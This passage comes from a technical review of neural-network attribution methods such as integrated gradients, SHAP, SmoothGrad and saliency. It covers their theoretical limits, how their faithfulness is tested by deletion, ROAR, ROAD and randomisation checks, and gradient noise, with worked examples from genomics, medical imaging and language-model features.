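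The prediction and gradient at one point determine a straight-line function completely, so the gradient is as informative as possible. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient becomes uninformative when they allow tiny wiggles, which keep the function within a small distance ε of a straight line but can make it steep at any particular point. The gradient at one point then reflects the wiggle. It becomes informative again if the researcher knows that the function's slopes and curvature are small. Similarly, SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general.

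Under their strict criterion, an explanation can rule out many functions and still count as uninformative if the remaining functions can fit random labels as well as the full set could. So the result does not imply that gradients of real networks are useless, but anyone defending them needs evidence that the network in question is smooth in the relevant range. Some of that evidence takes little compute. For a single feature, eleven predictions at evenly spaced points from 0 to 1 would reveal the peak in x(3 − 2x).

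Besides constructing functions, Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets. They report the results as ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the rate of false alarms as the threshold on the score changes. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and IG and SHAP often stayed close to it. This is the best answer to the objection about worst cases, because the methods failed at practical tasks on trained models that were not designed to make them fail. However, the paper gives no areas under the curves, so a reader has to judge by eye how far each method was from guessing. The finding is also specific to the tasks tested, since a method can be poor at predicting the effect of a nearby change and still rank motifs sensibly.

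### Asking the model directly

The paper proposes defining the task exactly and then evaluating the model repeatedly to solve it. For models A and B, no complete score can show whether the prediction rises near the input, but a researcher can find out by computing f(1) and f(1.1) in two forward passes.

A researcher can test whether a model responds to a feature at all by trying random values of it and checking whether the prediction changes. If at least 5% of the possible values would change the prediction, the chance that 59 random values all miss them is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The calculation requires no assumptions about the network's architecture or smoothness, but the researcher must decide which values count as possible and how large a change matters.

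Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that simply querying the model directly can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods once the task is concrete. ISM is a direct query, and it misses redundant motifs because it changes only one letter at a time. Testing every pair of letters in a 200-letter sequence would take 179,100 altered sequences (19,900 pairs of positions, each with nine combinations of new letters). Direct queries work best when the researcher already has a short list of questions.

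### DNA letters and genotypes

The theorem assumes that features are continuous, or discrete with more than a few values. One-hot DNA does not obviously qualify, because every entry in a real sequence's encoding is 0 or 1. For a model that uses only one such entry, with baseline 0 and input 1, the score f(1) − f(0) fully describes how the output changes with that entry on real DNA, so two such models with the same score cannot respond to it differently.

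Integrated gradients (IG) scores for a DNA sequence may not show how a mutation would change the prediction, because each position can hold any of four letters. Suppose a network adds up the weight of the letter at each position, and the weight for a G at position 50 is 0.4. With the all-zeros baseline, IG gives that G a score of 0.4 and gives the three absent letters 0. If the weight for a T there is 0, changing the G to a T lowers the prediction by 0.4. If the weight for a T is 0.9, the same change raises the prediction by 0.5. IG gives the original sequence the same scores in both cases, so a geneticist cannot use them to predict whether the mutation would raise or lower the prediction.

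Using background frequencies as the baseline (0.3 for T) fixes this example. The absent T then gets a score of (0 − 0.3) × 0.9 = −0.27 in the second case and 0 in the first. A researcher can tell the two networks apart by keeping all four scores at each position, but may lose the difference by adding them into one. For networks with interactions between positions, even four separate scores are not enough in general.

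Features with only two values can mislead through interactions alone. Consider a function with these outputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

At the input (1, 1), switching x₂ changes nothing, while switching x₁ changes the output from 1 to 0. Yet SHAP, with all four inputs equally likely as background, gives x₁ a score of zero and x₂ a nonzero score. The average output is 1.5. Fixing x₁ = 1 lowers the average to 1, and then fixing x₂ = 1 changes nothing. In the other order, fixing x₂ = 1 lowers the average to 0.5, and then fixing x₁ = 1 raises it to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives x₁ a score of (−0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0 and x₂ a score of (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5.

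*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) gives a general method for constructing functions like this one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one in 61.75% of the functions it examined. Those functions were not trained on data, so the percentage does not estimate how often a genomics network would produce such scores. The −0.5 is a correct average, since setting x₂ = 1 changes the output from 4 to 0 among background inputs with x₁ = 0. A reader would be wrong to treat this comparison with the background as the effect of changing this one input.

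Genotypes take only three values, but that is enough to construct a pair like models A and B. Suppose one model adds 0.3 cm to predicted height for one copy of a variant and 0.6 cm for two, while another adds 0.8 cm for one copy and 0.6 cm for two. For a person with two copies and a baseline of zero copies, every complete method gives the variant a score of 0.6 cm in both models. Yet having one copy fewer lowers the predicted height by 0.3 cm in the first model and raises it by 0.2 cm in the second.

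A model that multiplies the number of copies by a weight cannot behave like the second model. Its score and baseline determine the effect of every other genotype, and the theorem does not apply to it. The risk arises when a researcher uses a neural network because it can learn effects that are not proportional to the number of copies.

### Completeness against local dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, had earlier found a different conflict involving completeness. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function, w·x + b, within each. Srinivas and Fleuret thought it reasonable that the scores should stay the same throughout a region, because the model responds to changes in the same way everywhere in it. They call this property, which saliency has, weak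 dependence on the input.

They also use a broad version of completeness, which requires only that the input and the scores determine the prediction, or its difference from the baseline prediction when there is a baseline. They prove that no method can have both properties for piecewise-linear models in general.

With D features, the linear function in a region has D weights and one constant b, so D + 1 numbers describe it. Under weak dependence, the D scores depend only on those D + 1 numbers. Two different linear functions must then share the same scores, so the scores cannot determine the prediction. With one feature, for example, 2x and 2x + 1 both have a saliency of 2, but their predictions differ by 1 everywhere. This argument assumes that the scores vary smoothly with the weights, since one real number can otherwise encode two by alternating their digits, but no practical attribution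 method encodes numbers this way.

The conflict disappears if the network has no constant terms, because b is then zero. It also disappears if the input and the baseline lie in the same region, because b cancels.

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the drawback for integrated gradients (IG) with a baseline of (0, 0) and a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1.

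| Input | IG score of x₁ | IG score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three inputs, the prediction is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, yet x₂ has the higher score at (1.5, 1.5) and x₁ has the higher score at (4, 4). This happens because the scores include the part of the path below 1, where the prediction is more sensitive to x₂. That part is two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) but only a quarter of the path to (4, 4). Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive, but it is a fault only if the reader wants the slope at the input.

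Srinivas and Fleuret score the network's constants as well as its inputs. For a ReLU network, these "full-gradients" add up exactly to the prediction when the input gradients are multiplied by the input values. Without that multiplication, they stay the same within each region where the network is linear. For a biologist, this moves part of the explanation from DNA letters to internal parameters that match no position in the genome. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that merging all the scores into one map for display brings back the conflict between these two properties.

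Srinivas and Fleuret's result limits which properties a method's scores can have, and a method can avoid that limit by giving up completeness, as saliency does. Bilodeau and colleagues study what a person can infer from the scores of methods that keep completeness. Failing weak dependence does not by itself make an inference wrong. A linear model is exempt from both results, since it is an exception to the first and too simple for the second to apply, but a network of two ReLU units, like model B, is not exempt.

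## How faithfulness is tested and how the tests can mislead

The most direct way to check attribution scores is to change something they are supposed to describe and see whether the model responds as the scores imply. Most tests mask the high-scoring input features. Others train a new model, randomize the original model's weights or adjust its internal activations.

### Deletion, insertion and two related measures

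In a deletion test, the researcher masks features from highest score to lowest by replacing them with a neutral value such as zero or the average. After each step, the researcher reruns the model and plots the prediction against the share of features masked. A small area under this curve means that the prediction fell early, so the top-ranked features mattered to the model.

Suppose a model computes f = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0d, where each of the four features is 1 when present and 0 when masked. With all four present, it predicts 0.9.

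| Order of masking | None masked | 1 | 2 | 3 | All 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d (the true order) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| b, a, d, c | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| Average over all orders | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.500 |
| d, c, b, a (the reverse) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.675 |

Each step covers a quarter of the features, so the first area is 0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1/2) = 0.325. Random scores would, on average, get the mean area over all orders, and a method has to beat that mean to show anything. The area depends only on the order of the features. Scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 give the same area as scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1, so the test does not measure whether the sizes of the scores are right.

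Unlike a deletion test, an insertion test starts from a fully masked input and restores the highest-scoring features first, so a large area is good. In the true order the predictions are 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and the area is 0.675. For a model that adds up its features, the deletion and insertion areas have the same sum whatever the order (here 1.0), so the insertion test adds no information. It becomes useful when features interact.

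Two related measures pick a fixed number of top features instead of tracing a curve. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction falls when the researcher masks the top features, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the researcher keeps only the top features, and a small fall is good. In the earlier models with two binding sites, these measures can conflict if the researcher takes only site 1 as the top feature.

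| | Either site is enough | Both sites must be present |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with both sites | 1 | 1 |
| Fall when site 1 is masked (comprehensiveness) | 0, a poor result | 1, a good result |
| Fall when only site 1 is kept (sufficiency) | 0, a good result | 1, a poor result |

IG again gives each site 0.5 in both models, so only the model differs. If the researcher takes both sites as the top features, both measures give good results for both models. A poor result can therefore mean that the cut-off split a group of features that belong together.

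### Masked inputs and retraining

A masked input is unlike anything the model saw in training. If the prediction falls, it may be because important features are missing or because the input is unfamiliar, and the curve looks the same in both cases.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their network was 76.68% accurate at classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy dropped to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, but the original network could not use it because it had never seen such images.

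They therefore proposed remove and retrain (ROAR):

1. Compute scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged images, five for each setting.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal.

In ROAR, a good method should make accuracy fall faster than random removal does. Plain gradients, IG and Guided Backprop (a variant of the gradient that drops negative values as they pass back through ReLUs) did no better than random on three image collections, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores of 15 noisy copies of the image, did not help. Squaring the 15 scores before averaging them, or taking their variance, gave results far better than random. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific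 Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a poor ROAR result for IG, and notes that IG still satisfies completeness and sensitivity.

But ROAR replaces the model that the scores were meant to explain. Suppose that s is a signal, n is noise, and a model receives three features:

x₁ = s + n, x₂ = s − n, x₃ = n

Suppose a model is trained to predict s from three features, x₁ = s + n, x₂ = s − n and x₃ = n, and learns to compute x₁ − x₃, which equals s exactly. Replacing x₃ with zero changes the output to s + n and makes the prediction worse, so a deletion test correctly shows that this model depends on x₃. ROAR instead trains a new network without x₃. That network can learn (x₁ + x₂)/2, which also equals s, so its accuracy doesn't fall and x₃ looks unimportant.

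Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried a signal and all of which shared a much larger noise term. They tested what they considered the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features placed first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the bad ranking looked good. When they retrained, accuracy held until all 12 were gone, which they took as proof that retraining is necessary. But a least-squares model fitted to such data gives weight to the uninformative features to cancel the shared noise, so the original model did depend on them. ROAR correctly identified which features carry information about the answer, but the early fall in accuracy without retraining was at least partly right as a measure of faithfulness to the original model.

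### Information in the shape of the mask

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe a second problem with retraining in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. In their example, a network must identify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, and the researcher replaces it with a flat colour. The retrained network can then answer from the position of the flat patch, so accuracy stays high and the good method scores badly.

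On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a network trained only on masks from one variant of integrated gradients (IG), which show which pixels were removed but not their values, reached almost 80% accuracy. A network that saw the full images reached about 85%. A random mask contains no information about the category, so this leak favours random removal over any real method. It may explain part of the finding that gradients and IG do worse than random.

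Remove and debias (ROAD) makes masked pixels hard to spot by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are missing, it solves for all of their values together. The original network then classifies the resulting image without retraining.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods in two ways, by masking the most important pixels first and by masking the least important first. They compared the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When they filled the masked pixels with a fixed colour, the correlation was −0.01, even with retraining. When they used averages of neighbouring pixels instead, it was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely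 (0.84 for most important first and 0.94 for least important first). Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

ROAD keeps the original model, which is an advantage over ROAR if the question is faithfulness. But it measures the effect of losing information that neighbouring pixels cannot supply. Replacing a lone pixel in a smooth region with the average of its neighbours barely changes it, while a whole masked object is much harder to reconstruct. This probably contributes to the bias towards blurry maps that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports for both ROAR and ROAD. Similarly, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing one method's maps was enough to improve its ROAR result.

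*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD applies only to images, because it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. Neighbouring DNA letters can't be averaged, since there is no letter between A and G, so a deletion test on DNA needs another replacement, such as letters drawn at random.

### How the choices changed the result for breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much such choices matter in a medical setting. Their model, a vision transformer, classified MRI scans of single breasts as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses "attention" weights to control how much each patch influences the others. They kept 116 of their 1,022 scans for testing, and the model's accuracy on those was 0.57.

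The study masked patches in steps of 5%, using four replacements, and recorded the area under the deletion curve. The first two replacements were black and white, set ten standard deviations below and above the mean, outside the range of the test scans. The third was the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, removes the patch from the network's computation. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight a late layer's activity and produces a coarse heat map. HiResCAM is a modification of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention weights across layers.

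| Order of masking (a smaller area is better) | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat random masking by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. Black patches lowered the model's confidence almost equally fast wherever they fell. With attention masking, the gap between random and the best methods grew to 0.176. A poor replacement can therefore hide nearly all of the difference between a useful map and a random one. The two leading methods swapped places from column to column, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column, so the study doesn't show that either is better.

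The choice of class had a larger effect. Grad-CAM normally explains one class, such as "malignant", while a map of raw attention weights is the same for every class. To compare the two kinds fairly, Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each class-specific map over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, and the intervals for the two values are far apart. This took it from joint first among the class-specific methods to last among the eight maps that did not target a class, probably because an averaged map also marks patches that support the other classes, and masking those need not lower the confidence score the test measures. The normal version of Grad-CAM beat the attention maps partly because it used information about the class that they lacked.

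They say that the size of the masked patches can also matter, as can whether the researcher tracks the predicted class or the true one, but they do not compare the options for either choice. Patch size plausibly matters for the same reason as in ROAD, since the surroundings of a small patch reveal much of what was in it. The study used one model of moderate accuracy and 116 test scans, so its ranking of methods may not carry over to other models.

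### Scrambling the model

Randomisation checks change the model and keep the input fixed. If scores describe what a network has learned, they should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo and colleagues ran two versions of this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output layer down, and compares the attribution map after each stage with the original. The paper's ImageNet network took 17 stages. The second trains a network on shuffled image labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

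- Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially in both tests.
- Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM (the product of Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM) failed. Their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random.
- IG and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after many stages, and the sizes of the scores kept a similar ranking. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

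The mixed result comes from multiplying by the input. Where a pixel is 0, the score is 0 for any network, so the scores partly reproduce the shape of the input. The effect is especially strong for DNA. In a 200-letter sequence, 600 of the 800 one-hot numbers are 0, and with an all-zeros baseline both methods score them 0. Even if two networks have unrelated scores for the other 200, the rank correlation between their absolute scores over all 800 numbers averages about 0.97. A biologist who runs this check should compare only the scores of the 200 letters that are present.

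Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the task can determine the outcome of a sanity check. Each image in the MNIST dataset contains only a handwritten digit. A map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map for a random network may reasonably do so too, because there is nothing else to highlight. In that case, the method cannot be judged by whether the two maps are similar.

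Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. In another, they placed two ImageNet photographs side by side, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object, and both its maps and the plain gradient's clearly differed from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that comparing a method's maps with those of a random network gives no reason to prefer one of these methods over the other, and may be too weak a check to separate methods at all.

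Their evidence is mainly example maps that the reader compares by eye, which is a weak standard in this field. It is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop never depends on the model. On the original tasks, however, a reader still could not use the method's maps to tell a trained network from a scrambled one. A failure therefore applies to a method on a particular task, and researchers need to repeat the check on their own network and data.

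A pass is even weaker evidence. A method could use the network's weights only to seed a random-number generator and return the generated numbers as scores. Its maps would change completely with the weights, so it would pass both versions of the test even though its scores were worthless.

### Steering the features inside a language model

Some researchers change a model's internal signals instead of its input. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable idea.

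In one study, researchers fed film reviews to a language model and trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's features to predict whether a review is positive. They used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction. Separately, they steered the model by turning up one feature at a time and measured how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. They then compared the SHAP scores with these measured effects for 116 features.

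| Probe | Size of score against size of effect | Signed score against direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

The rank correlations for size were statistically significant but weak, and those for direction were indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers repeated the comparison on ten random draws of 20 features, no single result remained significant after correction for the number of tests, but 20 features are too few to reliably detect correlations this weak. IG, SHAP and gradient times input correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is faithful.

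This is a harsh test of SHAP because the scores explain the probe, while the effects are measured on the language model's own output. SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still do badly if the probe uses features that the language model does not.

Random sampling may also explain the directional result. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score equals its weight times the difference between its average activity in the evaluated reviews and in a background sample. Xie and Al-Moubayed drew both groups at random from the same collection, so this difference is mostly due to chance. If a feature has a weight of +2 and an average activity of 0.28 in the evaluated reviews and 0.30 in the background, its average score is −0.04, even though increasing its activity always pushes the probe towards "positive". The probe's plain weights, which don't depend on this difference, correlated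 with the direction of the effect at 0.410. The study is therefore good evidence against using the sign of an averaged score, but much weaker evidence against using the sign of a score for a single review. When features were switched off in single reviews and only active features were counted, the directional correlation was positive but small (0.144 and 0.094).

In another experiment, the researchers edited the sentences, so they partly knew the correct answer. SHAP separated the features that had changed from unrelated ones fairly well when the researchers added a clause such as "it was wonderful" (0.792 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing), but did little better than guessing when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word (0.520).

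### What a pass establishes and why rankings differ

A method that passes a deletion test has ranked features better than chance, as measured by how far one output falls when those features are replaced with a particular value. The result may not hold for a different output or replacement value. Passing also doesn't show that the sizes of the scores are right.

Tests meant to measure faithfulness can therefore rank the same methods differently. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied several tests to four attribution methods and an edge detector, using one network and the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When they masked the most important pixels first, gradient times input did best with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP did best with random colours. When they masked the least important pixels first, where a slower fall in the network's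 score is better, the ranking reversed. The edge detector, which does not use the network at all, was among the best, and gradient times input came last.

The reversal has two proposed explanations. First, an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and painting over those removes little information. Second, gradient times input and SHAP give some pixels negative scores, so masking the "least important" pixels first removes those that supposedly count against the prediction. This should raise the network's confidence, but it was already above 99% on 59% of the images and had little room to rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or lower, both methods did better than random masking.

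The test results also varied from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured whether each test ranked the methods in the same order for every image, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is chance. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. A method that scores best on average may therefore be a poor choice for the one sequence or scan that a scientist wants to explain. ROAR evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot test a single map. The scientist can instead run a deletion test on that input and compare the result with those from many random deletion orders.

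## Noise in gradients and disagreement between retrained models

A deletion test on one sequence evaluates one network's attribution scores at one input. A tiny change to the input, or a second training run on the same data, can produce a very different attribution map while barely changing the predictions. Much of this instability arises because training rewards correct predictions but does not directly constrain the network's gradients, which gradient-based methods use to compute their scores.

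### Why an accurate network can have erratic gradients

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the border between two of the network's linear regions, where a ReLU switches on or off. The prediction stays continuous there, so a network can have many of these kinks without losing accuracy.

Depth multiplies the kinks. The function T(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. If ten layers apply T one after another, the result is a sawtooth of 1,024 straight pieces with slopes of +1,024 and −1,024. This takes only 20 ReLUs, which side by side in a single layer could make at most 20 kinks. Now add a thousandth of the sawtooth to a simple model:

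f(x) = x + 0.001 × (T applied ten times to x)

The prediction never differs from x by more than 0.001, so no accuracy test would detect the sawtooth. But the prediction's slope alternates between 2.024 and −0.024 about a thousand times, so the saliency score for an input depends on which piece it falls on.

Real networks show behaviour similar to this function's. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked the gradient of a single pixel while they changed a photograph by an amount too small to see. The network classified every version of the photograph correctly, but the pixel's gradient fluctuated strongly relative to the largest gradient in the image.

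Gradients can also be arbitrary in directions where real data do not vary. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that decides on loans from an applicant's gender, income and taxes. Taxes are always 0.4 times income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant. The bank can therefore add any multiple of this expression to its model to change the gradient without changing any decision.

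| Model | Gradient for gender | Gradient for income | Gradient for taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Original + 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |

Gender dominates the first model's scores and looks negligible in the second's, although the two models agree on every applicant. Anders and colleagues prove more generally that if the data vary in only d of D possible directions, and d is much smaller than D, then any classifier can be replaced by one that agrees with it on all the data but whose gradients are close to any chosen map.

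The bank chose its extra term to hide discrimination. In an honestly trained network, the starting weights and the details of training determine the gradient in directions in which the data don't vary, so that part of the gradient is partly accidental. Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the data. In the loan models, income and taxes can only move together, in the ratio 1 to 0.4. Projecting either model's gradient onto that direction gives 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes and leaves gender at 0.9, so the two models now have the same scores, with gender by far the largest.

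### What SmoothGrad averages away

SmoothGrad deals with the kinks by averaging the gradients of n noisy copies of the input:

scoreᵢ = average over the n copies of ∂f/∂xᵢ, measured at x + noise

SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a blurred model, whose prediction at each point is the average of f over the neighbourhood, because averaging the gradients of f gives the gradient of its average. For the sawtooth model near x = 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 spreads the copies over hundreds of pieces, and the average slope approaches 1. With 50 copies, the result is typically about 0.14 away from 1, and halving that error takes four times as many copies.

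Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little further change beyond 50 noisy copies. Judging by eye on a random sample of 200 images, they found the smoothed maps more coherent than those of plain gradients or IG. They acknowledge that the speckle in a raw gradient map may be a true description of what the network does. A cleaner map is therefore not necessarily more faithful, and ordinary SmoothGrad did not help in the ROAR test.

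Whether the blurred score is better depends on the question. In the sawtooth model, a score of 1 predicts the effect of raising x by 0.1 far better than 2.024 or −0.024 does. But averaging cannot recover a slope that is absent from the whole neighbourhood. In the model with two redundant binding sites, min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the input (1, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each site almost never brings the sum below 1, so SmoothGrad still scores both sites at practically zero.

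The noise also pushes some input values outside the valid range. A fully white pixel, for example, becomes brighter than white in about half the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports "inherent noise" of up to 12.62% from this effect. That figure is based on the probability that a noisy value leaves the valid range, so it does not measure the error in the scores. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of the input, and FusionGrad, which adds noise to both.

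### Gradients that point away from real DNA

For DNA, researchers know exactly one of the directions that data leave unexplored. The four one-hot numbers for any real letter add up to 1, so all real DNA lies on the plane

x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T = 1

in the four-dimensional space of possible values. Majdandzic and colleagues call the part of this plane without negative values the simplex. Training and test sequences all lie on it, so a network is free to do anything away from it. For example, adding 0.6 × (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1) at one position changes no prediction for any DNA sequence, but it raises all four gradients at that position by 0.6.

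Their correction removes the component of the gradient that is perpendicular to the plane.

1. Raising all four numbers equally moves straight away from the plane, so the perpendicular direction of length 1 is n = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2.
2. The length of the gradient G along n is G·n = (G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T)/2.
3. The perpendicular part of the gradient is (G·n) × n. Each of its four entries is (G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T)/4, which is the mean gradient μ at that position.
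4. Subtracting it leaves G_A − μ, G_C − μ, G_G − μ and G_T − μ.

Suppose the sequence has a C at some position, with these gradients:

| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gradient | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Corrected gradient | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The correction changes the C's score from 0.5 to −0.1. If the model were linear, changing the C to an A would raise the prediction by 0.4, changing it to a G would raise it by 0.2, and changing it to a T would lower it by 0.2. On average the C is therefore slightly worse than its alternatives, as the corrected score shows, but a biologist reading the original map would conclude that it supports the prediction. The correction does not change the differences between letters. For example, the A scores 0.4 more than the C both before (0.9 − 0.5) and after (0.3 − (−0.1)).

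The angle α between the gradient and the plane measures how much of the gradient is perpendicular:

sin α = (G·n) ÷ (length of G) = 1.2 ÷ 1.28 = 0.94, so α is about 70 degrees.

To find out how common large angles are, Majdandzic and colleagues trained four convolutional network designs, two shallow and two deep, on their artificial sequences with planted motifs. (Convolutional networks slide small pattern detectors along the sequence.) They trained each design 50 times from different random starting weights. In a typical map, 20–40% of positions had an angle above 30 degrees, 10–20% above 45 degrees and 5–15% above 60 degrees. Networks trained on ChIP-seq data gave similar results.

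A random direction in four dimensions would make an angle of more than 30 degrees with the plane 39% of the time, more than 45 degrees 18% of the time and more than 60 degrees 6% of the time. So at many positions the gradient is not much better aligned with the plane than a random direction would be. Many of the large angles occur where the scores are small, which makes this less worrying. Larger random starting weights produced larger perpendicular components, as expected if training changes little in that direction.

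The correction consistently improved the match between the scores and the planted motifs for saliency, IG, SmoothGrad and expected gradients. The paper calls the gains substantial but shows them only in plots, with no summary number in the text. Of its three measures, cosine similarity gives the weakest evidence. It compares the full map with a table of true scores that add up to zero at every position. Removing the perpendicular part shrinks the map without changing its overlap with that table, so any positive similarity must rise. The other two measures test whether letters inside motifs score higher than letters outside them. Gains on these are better evidence because the correction does not guarantee them.

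The ChIP-seq test has a similar weakness. Nobody knows the true scores for real DNA, so Majdandzic and colleagues used the average saliency map of 50 networks in their place and checked whether the correction moved individual maps closer to it. If the perpendicular parts are random, they largely cancel in the average, and removing them from any one map will bring it closer to that average almost automatically.

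For IG, a researcher should apply the correction before multiplying by the difference between input and baseline. With an all-zeros baseline, the scores after multiplication at the position above would be 0, 0.5, 0 and 0, and subtracting their mean of 0.125 would give the C a score of 0.375, which has the wrong sign. An all-zeros baseline also lies off the plane, so the correction breaks completeness. With a shuffled sequence as the baseline, the four differences at each position add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from the gradients leaves the total unchanged.

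Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying the correction, which takes one line of code and rarely made a map look worse. They add that it cannot remove other kinds of noise. One of these is specific to DNA. Real sequences occupy only the corners of the simplex, where one letter is 1 and the others are 0, so there are no data between the corners either. The data determine how much the prediction differs between a C and an A, but if the model's function bends between them, the slope at the C can have the opposite sign from that difference. ISM evaluates the model only at the corners, so it avoids this problem too.

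### Small changes to the input

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) argues that an explanation should stay roughly constant near the input it explains. Similarly, *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, holds that a small input change that does not affect the decision should not change the scores much. Explanations of image networks badly violate this requirement.

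Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 units on the usual 0 to 255 scale. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for plain gradients, DeepLIFT and IG alike. The researchers then searched, in 300 small steps, for changes of the same size that would disrupt the scores most. In one example, the high scores moved from a truck to a cloud above it, though the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. IG was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

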